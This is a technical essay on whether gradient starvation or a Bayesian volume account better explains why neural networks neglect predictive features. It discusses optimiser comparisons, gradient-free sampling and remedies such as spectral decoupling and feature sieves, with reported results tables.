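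Neither effect grows with the number of examples. In the earlier example, where the posterior switched from a shortcut to a fuller solution at 8,100 examples, an advantage of 50 for the shortcut would delay the switch until about 9,200. But if two solutions fit equally well, such constants can decide the outcome, because a difference of 1 in the learning coefficient amounts to only 9.2 with 10,000 examples.

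Amplifying a feature therefore distinguishes starvation from a Bayesian account with a prior on the coefficient alone, but not from one with a fixed prior on the weights. A cleaner experiment would also divide the feature's starting weights, and the standard deviation of their prior, by $g$. This would keep the untrained network and the posterior over functions the same as without the gain, but gradient descent would still learn the feature $g^2$ times as fast. In the two-feature example, training from zero without a penalty would leave feature 2 with 92% of the margin, whereas the MAP estimate would give it 10%.

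In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied two properties of features separately in synthetic data. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Even networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units relied too much on the more available, less predictive feature, while linear models showed little of this bias. The result doesn't show that learning speed causes the bias, because the researchers explain it with the neural tangent kernel, and a wide Bayesian network with a fixed prior also has a kernel that depends on the size of its inputs.

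Photographs are a less controlled case. Any image can be split into low-frequency components, such as smooth shading, and high-frequency ones, such as the fine weave of a cloth. The low frequencies carry most of an image's energy, so they resemble an amplified feature. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* examined tasks where fine detail matters most, including classifying textiles, tissue samples and ground surfaces. Networks relied mainly on a few low-frequency components. Deleting some of these from both the training and the test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, even when the test images were similar to the training images, so the networks had been underusing the more predictive fine detail.

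The researchers reached similar conclusions with different architectures, optimisers, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. Their results show that the neglect is common but don't explain why it happens. Low-frequency components are large, but also few and smooth, so deleting them removes both the quickly learned solution and the simple one. A better test would be to reduce their amplitude instead of deleting them, and adjust the starting weights and prior to match.

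### Reordering the data

Bayesian models usually treat data as exchangeable, meaning that the order of the examples doesn't affect the probability of the dataset. The posterior is calculated by multiplying one factor per example, so the order doesn't affect it either. The order can affect the result of gradient descent, because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one.

Training is path-dependent when the final model depends on the order and details of training, even if the data and objective stay the same. Gradient starvation is one possible cause. Sudden late changes that erase early structure would make training less path-dependent.

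This matters for predicting which behaviours training will instil. Suppose a developer checks halfway through training whether a language model answers honestly. If training is strongly path-dependent, early habits tend to persist, so the check is evidence about the finished model and an early correction may last. But another laboratory following almost the same recipe could get a different model. If path dependence is weak, the developer can reason about the finished model from the data and the prior, without following the training history, but has less reason to rely on the halfway check.

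Variation between random starts is weaker evidence of path dependence than it may seem, because independent draws from a posterior also differ from each other. Better evidence would come from training two groups of networks on the same examples, the same number of times but in different orders, and finding a consistent difference in their results. If one group first trains on cats and dogs of equal brightness and the other never sees those pictures, the groups have different data, so a Bayesian would also expect their results to differ.

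Ash and Adams (2020) came close to such a test in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained some image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and others on the whole dataset from random weights. Both kinds fitted the training data about equally well, but the ones that started with half the data were less accurate on new images. Those classifiers also had extra training on the first half, which is a small confound because both kinds had the same objective at the end.

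This result rules out the claim that training always ends in a typical draw from the posterior for the final dataset. It doesn't show that an early feature starved a later one, because the experiment measured overall accuracy, not which features the networks used. The experiments on learning order and representations don't show starvation either. The feature learned first left a larger trace in the hidden layer, but the features didn't share an error signal.

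Psychologists faced a similar choice between theories when studying blocking, in which a rat that has learned to expect a shock after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Error-driven theories explain this by saying that the light already predicts the shock, leaving no error to drive learning about the tone, while Bayesian theories say that the light already explains the shock, leaving little reason to credit the tone. Their predictions differ when the order is reversed, so that the shock follows the light and tone together first and the light alone afterwards. If the shock has size 1 and the two cues start out equal, both theories give each cue a weight of 0.5 after the first phase. In the second phase, an error-driven rule raises the light's weight to 1 and leaves the absent tone's at 0.5. A Bayesian learner has inferred that the two weights add up to 1,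 so as it raises the light's weight it lowers the tone's to 0, an effect called backward blocking. *Explaining Away in Weight Space* (Dayan and Kakade, 2000) models this by tracking the negative correlation between the two weights. Experimenters have found backward blocking in people and, under some conditions, in rats, which counts against the simplest error-driven rule. Gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss is exactly that rule, so the same reversal could be tried on neural networks.

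### Changing the optimiser

Changing the optimiser does not change the Bayesian posterior, but under gradient starvation different optimisers could produce very different results, because they respond differently to a shrinking error signal.

Adam, for example, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If all the gradients shrink together, this division largely cancels the shrinkage. An idealised version would move every weight by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. In the $(3,1)$ example, both weights would then grow at the same rate, and feature 2 would supply a quarter of the margin instead of a tenth. Its weight would also grow as fast as if feature 1 were absent. If the shared error signal is the main cause of suppression, Adam should relieve much of it, at least when training continues after the loss is already low. Real Adam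 departs from the idealised version because small batches add noise and different examples have different error signals.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, compared three optimisers on networks with one hidden layer: SGD with momentum, Adam, and Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out step sizes along different directions of a weight matrix. In the vote task, the label was the majority of 17 weak, noisy signals, and a stronger cue matched the label in about 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. In the rare-pattern task, the label was the product of two signs. The pair that mattered changed from example to example, and one pair mattered in only 10% of them. In the parity task, the label was the product of all the signs, so leaving out even one made the rest useless.

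| Test accuracy | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote task, examples where the cue is wrong | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Vote task, after training without the cue | 80.4% | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| Rarest pattern | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Rarest pattern, with weights on background noise frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |
| Parity of 10 signs | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% |

All three optimisers learned to use the votes when the cue was absent but relied heavily on the cue when it was present. Adam outperformed SGD by less than three percentage points on the examples where the cue was wrong. This small difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared, shrinking error signal causes most of the suppression. It does not conclusively refute that idea, because a tenth of the training examples contradicted the cue and kept some error signals large.

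The differences between optimisers also don't fit a general tendency to starve features. Muon relied most on the cue in the vote task. In the rare-pattern task, which also contained a misleading cue, Muon did best on examples where the cue was wrong, scoring 83.4% against 81.7% for SGD and 72.3% for Adam. That cue was less reliable, and the tasks differed in other ways, so it would be risky to call any of the three optimisers more prone to shortcuts.

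The parity task had no competing cue, so starvation by another predictive feature can't explain the differences between optimisers there. With 11 signs, training accuracy was between 78.6% and 79.6% for all three optimisers, but test accuracy was 63.4% for SGD, 55.8% for Adam and 52.3% for Muon. An optimiser can therefore affect which rule a network learns even when no features compete. Muon's low scores may partly reflect its tuning, because its best learning rate in this range was always the lowest one that Zhang and Liu tried.

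Zhang and Liu also found that noise could suppress the learning of a rule. In another task, 3,044 of the 3,124 inputs were irrelevant, and twenty optimiser configurations all scored about 50% on the hardest half of the examples. When the researchers froze the weights on the irrelevant inputs at their starting values but left the inputs in place, the three main optimisers scored between 68% and 71%. Removing the irrelevant inputs only after training made no difference. The unrestricted networks may have reduced their errors by memorising accidental patterns in the noise, which would leave little gradient for learning the real rule. Zhang and Liu do not choose a mechanism, since noise also affects which hidden units are active. Freezing 97% of the weights also changes the set of possible networks, and therefore the posterior.

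The comparisons use three random seeds, a fixed training budget, and learning rates and stopping points chosen separately for each optimiser. They show which rules the networks learned with each optimiser under those conditions, but the networks may have stopped at different stages of a similar learning path. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Muon led SGD by more than 10 percentage points after ten passes through the data but trailed it after 200.

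Mingard and colleagues also found effects that the posterior can't explain, since the data and model stayed the same. When they trained a network on handwritten digits with Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Raising the learning rate fourfold at the larger batch size reduced the error to 2.14%. These effects are modest compared with the overall preference for accurate functions, which all the optimisers shared. Since they all follow gradients, that shared preference could still come from gradient descent itself.

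### Training without gradients

The most direct way to exclude gradient starvation is to find the weights without gradients. Guess-and-check does this by drawing random weights until a draw gets every training example right, which amounts to sampling from the posterior. No feature is learned before another, and no error signal shrinks.

Suppression can still occur, as in the earlier samples from the full posterior. In the $(3,1)$ example, if we draw both weights from the same Gaussian centred on zero, feature 2 again has a positive weight in about 60% of the accepted draws. This share rises to 100% if we delete feature 1, and falls to 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, if we make feature 1 ten times as strong as feature 2.

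Guess-and-check is impractical for a large network with many training examples, because almost no random draw of weights would fit them all. Mingard and colleagues instead used an approximation based on wide networks. As a randomly initialised network gets wider, the joint distribution of its outputs approaches a Gaussian, so the network can be treated as a Gaussian process. They could then use standard formulas to condition on the training labels and sample the outputs on test images, without drawing any weights. These formulas were enough for squared loss, which treats the labels as noisy numbers. Cross-entropy required a further approximation, expectation propagation, which made the probabilities less accurate.

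They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images. In one experiment, they trained a network with SGD a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images, and drew a million samples from the approximate posterior. About $10^{30}$ labellings of the test images were possible, but the same few tens of them made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Functions found by both methods accounted for 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior samples.

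The agreement was much weaker when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. SGD then had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior. Functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of the probability under SGD. Mingard and colleagues' rough explanation for both results is that training should reach the largest solution from the most starting points when solutions differ in volume by many orders of magnitude. Other influences on training matter more when the differences are smaller, as with random labels.

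These experiments are strong evidence that the posterior predicts which accurate functions SGD finds on ordinary test images, but they are a poor test for starvation. A network that uses only brightness and one that uses both brightness and ears give the same labels to every altered cat and dog picture, so by this measure they are the same function. The 100 test images could distinguish them only if the two features disagreed in some of those images. The Gaussian process is also the limit in which hidden features don't adapt to the labels, so it leaves out the process by which an early feature might prevent another from forming.

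### How much larger is the simple solution?

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, ran guess-and-check directly on small image tasks. They drew the weights of a network with over 10,000 parameters uniformly between −1 and 1, and used 2 to 32 training images from two classes. The network was flexible enough to fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, yet the networks found by guessing were about as accurate as those trained with SGD.

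That comparison depends on matching the networks by training loss. Most successful guesses classify the training images correctly by only a small margin, and SGD does much better than these. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights in each layer to a standard size and compared networks with similar losses. For larger datasets they used other gradient-free methods, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping the improvements. They conclude that good generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the choice of optimiser. But they acknowledge that the step-by-step searches don't directly test whether good solutions have more volume, because the results, like those of gradient descent, can depend on the path taken.

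Their most relevant result concerns the slab data of Shah and colleagues, where both a linear feature and more complex slab features predict every label. The solution that uses the linear feature apparently occupies about $10^{-4}$ of the weight space, and the one that uses the slabs about $10^{-10}$. Guess-and-check would therefore find the slab solution about once for every million times it found the linear one. If the slab solution's volume is similar when the linear feature is absent, guess-and-check would find it after around ten billion draws. Deleting the linear feature would then lead guess-and-check to solutions that use the slabs, as it does with SGD.

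Some methods estimate volume by starting from a trained network and measuring how far the weights can move in random directions before the loss gets too high. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that this can make a small region look large if a random direction happens to line up with a rare flat one. But it also notes that such errors don't matter when the volumes differ by much more than the error. A gap of six orders of magnitude is probably large enough to tolerate considerable error, although an estimate made on one synthetic dataset is weak evidence about the size of the gap in photographs.

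In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in images, using datasets in which several cues, such as colour and shape, predicted the label equally well. Networks consistently relied on some cues over others, especially colour, and solutions based on those cues were far more abundant in weight space. Since all the cues were equally predictive, differences in predictivity can't explain this preference. But the results don't show whether the networks used colour because those solutions are abundant or because networks learn colour quickly.

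### Does guessing really match gradient descent?

Later work disputes the general claim that guessing generalises as well as SGD. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two conflicting results. Peleg and Hein found that randomly sampled networks generalised worse than SGD, and attributed the earlier agreement to the choice of initialisation and the way Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with methods from molecular dynamics and found that typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as carefully tuned SGD, or better. But in one of their examples, this advantage disappeared in wide enough networks.

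The first study had used at most 32 training examples and the second many more. To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so that volume could be measured by counting weight settings. Even the smallest of these networks had about $2^{76{,}000}$ possible settings, too many to count individually, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It walks at random through the settings and is gradually steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The number of settings with each combination can be calculated from the amount of steering needed to visit all combinations equally often.

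In tests on three architectures and two image datasets, with 30, 300 and 600 training examples, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the number of examples grew. Similarly, Mingard and colleagues found that SGD matched the posterior more closely as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. This evidence suggests that the Bayesian account predicts ordinary test accuracy better when data are plentiful. But 600 images is still a small training set, and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) describes the question as open for wide and deep networks.

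The dispute is also about how well solutions generalise, rather than which features they use. Two solutions can generalise equally well to ordinary test data while using different features, such as brightness and ears in the altered photographs. Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume of "generalising" solutions is a poor basis for an explanation, because which solutions generalise depends on the test data. They consider a prior that favours simple functions more basic. Because feature competition concerns which features a solution uses, the slab measurement is more informative about it than any of the comparisons of test accuracy, even though it covers only one artificial dataset.

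If the slab result holds up, starvation isn't necessary for a preference for the simple feature, because the preference appears even without gradients. Starvation could still occur in ordinary training. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that SGD suppresses the XOR feature in their model once the shortcut has made the margins large, and a difference in volume wouldn't change that result. Both causes could contribute to the preference, and either might be enough to produce it.

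The slab data would be a good way to test the two explanations against each other. Researchers could amplify the slab features and shrink their starting weights and prior to match. The simple solution would keep its million-to-one advantage in volume, but gradient descent would learn the slabs much faster than before. If the networks then relied on the slabs, volume could not explain which features they used. If they still ignored the slabs at every level of amplification, the speed of learning would be an unlikely explanation.

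## What do the remedies show about the cause?

If gradient starvation makes networks neglect useful features, preventing it should make them use those features. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which often works. But a Bayesian can usually explain the improvement too, because the remedy also changes which solutions have high posterior probability.

### A penalty on the logits

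Spectral decoupling penalises the squared logits instead of the squared weights, which removes the matrix $US^2U^T$ that couples the examples in the dual equation of the 2021 theory. The square of a margin equals the square of the logit, so the new loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \left[\log(1+e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m_i^2\right]$$

Moving the weights in the direction of feature $j$ now costs $s_j^2$ times as much as it did under the weight penalty. For given error signals, the best weights therefore contain an extra factor of $1/s_j^2$ for each feature, which cancels the $s_j^2$ in the matrix:

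$$m = \frac{1}{\lambda}US^2S^{-2}U^T\alpha = \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha_i}{dt} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i} - \frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

Each example's equation now contains only its own error signal. (The cancellation requires $UU^T$ to be the identity, which holds if the network has enough weights to give the training examples any combination of margins.)

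The equation is also the same for every example, so all examples end with the same margin, 3.36 when $\lambda = 0.01$. In the earlier two-row example, tripling the strength of feature 1 lowered the response to feature 2 from 0.90 to 0.62. With the logit penalty, that response is 0.67 however strong feature 1 is.

Making the margins equal can also undo reliance on a shortcut. In the earlier linear model, where the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the shortcut's weight settled near 1.1. Its two examples, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, can have equal margins only if that weight is zero. With a logit penalty of 0.01, the weight falls below 0.001 by time 1,000.

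But the penalty doesn't help when both features point to the right answer in fixed proportion, as in the $(3,1)$ example. Training from zero still moves the weights along $(3,1)$, so feature 2 still supplies a tenth of the margin, which is only 0.34 because training now stops at a total margin of 3.36. The penalty decouples the theory's perpendicular directions, which need not correspond to features such as brightness and ear shape.

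### How well it worked, and under what conditions

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on three kinds of image task:

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling | How they chose the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colours reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% | accuracy on the test environment |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 40.35% | 83.24% | worst-group accuracy |
| CIFAR-10, perturbed pictures | 30.1% | 67.7% | average of ordinary and perturbed accuracy |

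The Colored MNIST task was again to separate digits of 5 or more from lower ones. Colour matched the label in 90% of pictures from one training source and 80% from another, but in only 10% of test pictures. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. A network trained with spectral decoupling on the pooled sources did about as well as two methods that need to know which source each picture came from. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0% accuracy.

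The researchers tested the networks on four versions of the test pictures: grey digits, coloured digits, blank grey images and blank coloured images. On the blank coloured images, networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to follow colour. But the penalty made the predictions less certain, raising their entropy from 0.00 to 0.41. On the coloured digits, the network trained without the penalty scored 23.9% and the one trained with it scored 67.2%. The penalty had left the colour feature in place but allowed shape to outweigh it.

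The ordinary network's rise from 9.4% to 23.9% suggests that it had learned something about shape too. At least part of the gain may therefore have come from reweighting a feature the network already had. The researchers also switched on the penalty only after 450 training steps, when the network had probably already learned colour. If so, learning colour first did not permanently prevent the network from using shape.

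But relief from starvation can't be the whole explanation. If the two sources were equally large, colour matched the label in 85% of the training pictures and shape in 75%. A network that had learned both features perfectly and weighed them to suit the training data would follow colour whenever they disagreed, and so score about 10% on the test. The network with the penalty was right on only 70.0% of the training pictures, fewer than colour alone would get right, so the penalty had moved it away from the rule that best fitted the training data. Tuning on the test environment favoured this shift. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that such tuning isn't generally possible, and present the result only as evidence that the penalty gives some control over which features a network learns.

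The CelebA result used a variant of the penalty that pulls the network's outputs towards a target instead of zero. The researchers tuned the target and the penalty's size separately for each class, making four hyperparameters in all. They gave blond hair, the rarer class, a higher target and a weaker penalty. This probably made the network predict "blond" more often, which would improve accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, whether or not starvation had caused the errors.

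On CIFAR-10, penalising a network's logits raised its accuracy under an attack that used the network's own gradients to alter each picture slightly and provoke a mistake. This suggests that the decision boundary lay further from the original pictures. But the penalty also changes the gradients that the attack uses, so testing with one attack of this kind may overstate the improvement. The test also doesn't show whether the network learned any feature it had previously neglected.

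### Later evaluations

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) compared seven remedies, using the same architecture and tuning procedure for every method on a given dataset. On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised average accuracy over the four groups from 80.3% to 88.6%. On questions about photographs, where some answers were much rarer than others, it raised accuracy from 44.8% to 46.9%. Each figure comes from a single run.

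The penalty didn't help on Biased MNIST, a dataset in which seven properties, including background colour and texture, each matched the digit in 70% of the training pictures. Accuracy was 41.3% with it and 42.0% without it. The 30% of exceptions for each property should have kept many error signals large, so the failure isn't strong evidence against starvation where exceptions are rare. Another method reached 56.6% by giving more weight to examples on which a deliberately biased network performed poorly.

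*Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) recommends the penalty for all neural networks intended for clinical use. Given the Biased MNIST result, this recommendation seems too broad, because hospital images can also contain several misleading cues at once.

### A second explanation for the same penalty

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that spectral decoupling works because it evens out the margins. Its example is a linear task with a feature of strength 1 that always gives the right answer, a shortcut of strength 10 that is right 90% of the time, and 298 noise inputs. An ordinary linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified them all correctly, with a loss of about $10^{-9}$, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut was usually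 wrong.

The model had used the shortcut for the examples that agreed with it and memorised the exceptions using the noise inputs. As training continues, the weights approach the maximum-margin direction, which reaches a given minimum margin with the shortest weights. A large shortcut needs only a small weight. If only one of the 1,000 examples is an exception, the reliable feature alone needs a weight of 1, and so a squared weight length of 1, to give every example a margin of at least 1. Combining the shortcut with noise typically achieves this with a squared length of only about 0.04. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature if the exceptions are few enough, the shortcut is strong enough and there are enough noise inputs. This can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

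In contrast, they prove that a model with fewer weights than examples must use only the reliable feature if it gives every example the same margin. They therefore recommend margin control, a family of losses that stop decreasing once the margin passes some point. One of these losses follows ordinary cross-entropy up to a margin of $u$ and then mirrors it, so margins of $u+1$ and $u-1$ give the same loss. Spectral decoupling, another member of the family, brought test accuracy to 100% in the linear task.

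They also argue that starvation theory can't explain this success. Theorem 2 assumes weak coupling, which they take to mean that any two training examples are nearly perpendicular. In the linear task, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product of about 101 before noise. This is a fair objection to using the theorem here, but it doesn't rule out suppression through a shared error signal, which doesn't require weak coupling.

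The cancellation in the dual equation doesn't depend on weak coupling either, but it fails in this task because there are 1,000 examples and only 300 weights. The model therefore can't choose every margin freely, so $UU^T$ is not the identity and the examples remain coupled. Equal margins are still optimal because the reliable feature can produce them by itself. Where the cancellation holds, it also leads to equal margins, so the uniform-margin explanation covers both cases.

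Both explanations are about the optimum, which is the same whichever feature the model learns first. The penalty's success in the linear task therefore can't show that the order of learning caused the original failure.

Puli and colleagues tested four margin-control losses on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a misleading cue for toxicity. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

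| Training loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Logarithmic penalty on squared logits | 82.8% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| Cross-entropy with damped margins | 79.4% | 78.6% | 69.6% |
| Mirrored cross-entropy | 81.1% | 75.9% | 67.8% |

Ordinary training scored far higher on CelebA here than in the 2021 experiment, where it reached 40.35%, so spectral decoupling raised accuracy by about 9 points instead of 43. The setups differ, and the two runs of ordinary training varied widely. But Puli and colleagues found that the learning rate and the weight penalty could change ordinary training's accuracy by more than 20 points, so some of the original 43-point gain may have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

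The researchers chose these settings using group labels in a validation set. When they used only class labels, the accuracy of spectral decoupling fell to 70.3% on CelebA, 78.7% on Waterbirds and 67.8% on CivilComments, but it was still 7 to 13 points higher than with ordinary training. Tuning on the groups the penalty is meant to help therefore doesn't explain all of its success.

Below its threshold, the mirrored loss has the same values and gradients as cross-entropy, so it can't work by decoupling the features from the start of training. Above the threshold, examples that agree with the shortcut begin to push the shortcut's weight down, while the exceptions still push the reliable feature's weight up. A supporter of the starvation account could reply that this restores an error signal where cross-entropy would have left almost none.

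### Removing the early feature

A remedy can also remove the feature a network would otherwise rely on, instead of limiting how confident the network becomes. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, attach a small auxiliary network to one of the main network's middle layers. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from that layer's features, without changing the main network. At regular intervals, they freeze the auxiliary network and adjust the main network's earlier layers until the auxiliary network can only guess. This erases features that are easy to decode at that depth and leaves the later layers to find others.

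They tested the sieve on the kind of paired digits and photographs that Shah and colleagues had used. With ordinary training, a decoder could partly recover the photograph's class from early layers, but less well from later ones. The sieve suppressed the digit in the early layers and made the photograph's class easier to decode from the later ones.

The effect on the network's answers was smaller. When the researchers randomised the digits, accuracy was 62.4% with the sieve and 58.1% without it. When they randomised the photographs, accuracy with the sieve was 48.9%, no better than chance, so the network had stopped relying on the digit without learning to use the photograph well. In the earlier experiment, a network trained on the photographs alone reached about 95%. If competition from the digit were the only obstacle, removing it should have helped much more. But the sieve may also have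 erased early features that the network needed to recognise cars and trucks, since those features also predict the label.

The sieve did much better on a task of recognising human activities, where the backgrounds were misleading and no training picture contradicted them. Tiwari and Shenoy raised test accuracy from 35.3% to 65.7%, using only ordinary validation pictures for tuning. Their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the sieve may have preserved useful features instead of helping the network form new ones. A baseline labelled "SSL+ERM", presumably ordinary training after self-supervised pretraining, reached 60.9%. Different starting features may therefore explain most of the gain.

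*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* removes the early feature from the pictures themselves. Deleting a few low-frequency components raised ordinary accuracy by up to 10%, as mentioned earlier, accuracy under artificial fog by up to 40%, and accuracy on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds by up to 8%.

Even deleting only the lowest component, which represents the average brightness of each colour channel, raised accuracy on pictures of ground surfaces from 69.0% to 76.0% with SGD and from 69.7% to 76.1% with Adam. These figures are averages over six combinations of training settings. The result resembles the cats and dogs case, except that here average brightness was unreliable even on ordinary test pictures.

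Deletion sometimes lowered ordinary accuracy. The drop was about 1% on galaxies and satellite images, although accuracy on corrupted versions of those images improved by up to 3% to 7%. On textiles, ordinary accuracy fell for both vision transformers in the study.

These gains don't measure starvation cleanly, because the researchers also deleted the components from the test pictures. Average brightness could then no longer mislead the classifier, even if its other features were no better than before. The fog results have a similar problem, because fog mainly affects low frequencies and the researchers deleted those after adding the fog, which removed part of it.

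### What a successful remedy can prove

In an appendix, the low-frequency study cites both gradient starvation and the larger volume of simple solutions to explain its results. Both explanations fit because the deletion removes the quickly learned solution and the simple one together.

A logit penalty changes the objective but not the data, and this can reverse the posterior odds. In the earlier linear model with the 90% shortcut, one setting of the weights has 3.36 on the reliable feature and 0 on the shortcut, and another has 3.36 and 1.1. With 1,000 examples and before accounting for the prior, cross-entropy favours the second setting by about a million to one. Adding the logit penalty of 0.01 changes the odds to more than two billion to one in favour of the first. A Bayesian could therefore predict the improvement without considering how either feature was learned.

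Sorted by what they change, the remedies look like this:

| Remedy or change | Training data | Objective | Could a changed posterior explain a gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling and other margin control | same | changed | yes |
| Feature sieve | same | changed, by the forgetting step | yes |
| Deleting low-frequency components | changed | same | yes |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | changed | same | yes |
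| Stronger weight penalty | same | changed | yes |
| Different learning rate, optimiser or order of examples | same | same | no |

Only the last row can distinguish between the two accounts, and most of the published remedies belong to other rows. Puli and colleagues found large differences on CelebA that come close to distinguishing them, but they varied the learning rate and the weight penalty together. They attribute the benefit of larger values to unstable training that keeps margins from growing. If the learning rate alone had the same effect, a change in the posterior couldn't explain it.

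Researchers could still use the other remedies in a fair test by applying them only temporarily. They could train one group of networks with spectral decoupling until the networks used the neglected feature, then switch to ordinary cross-entropy on the original data. A second group would use ordinary cross-entropy throughout. Both groups would finish with the same data and objective, so a Bayesian would expect any difference in feature use to disappear with enough further training. If the first group kept using the feature while the second still neglected it, the final solution would depend on the route training took. Training would have to continue for a long time after the switch, because the influence of the starting weights can fade slowly.
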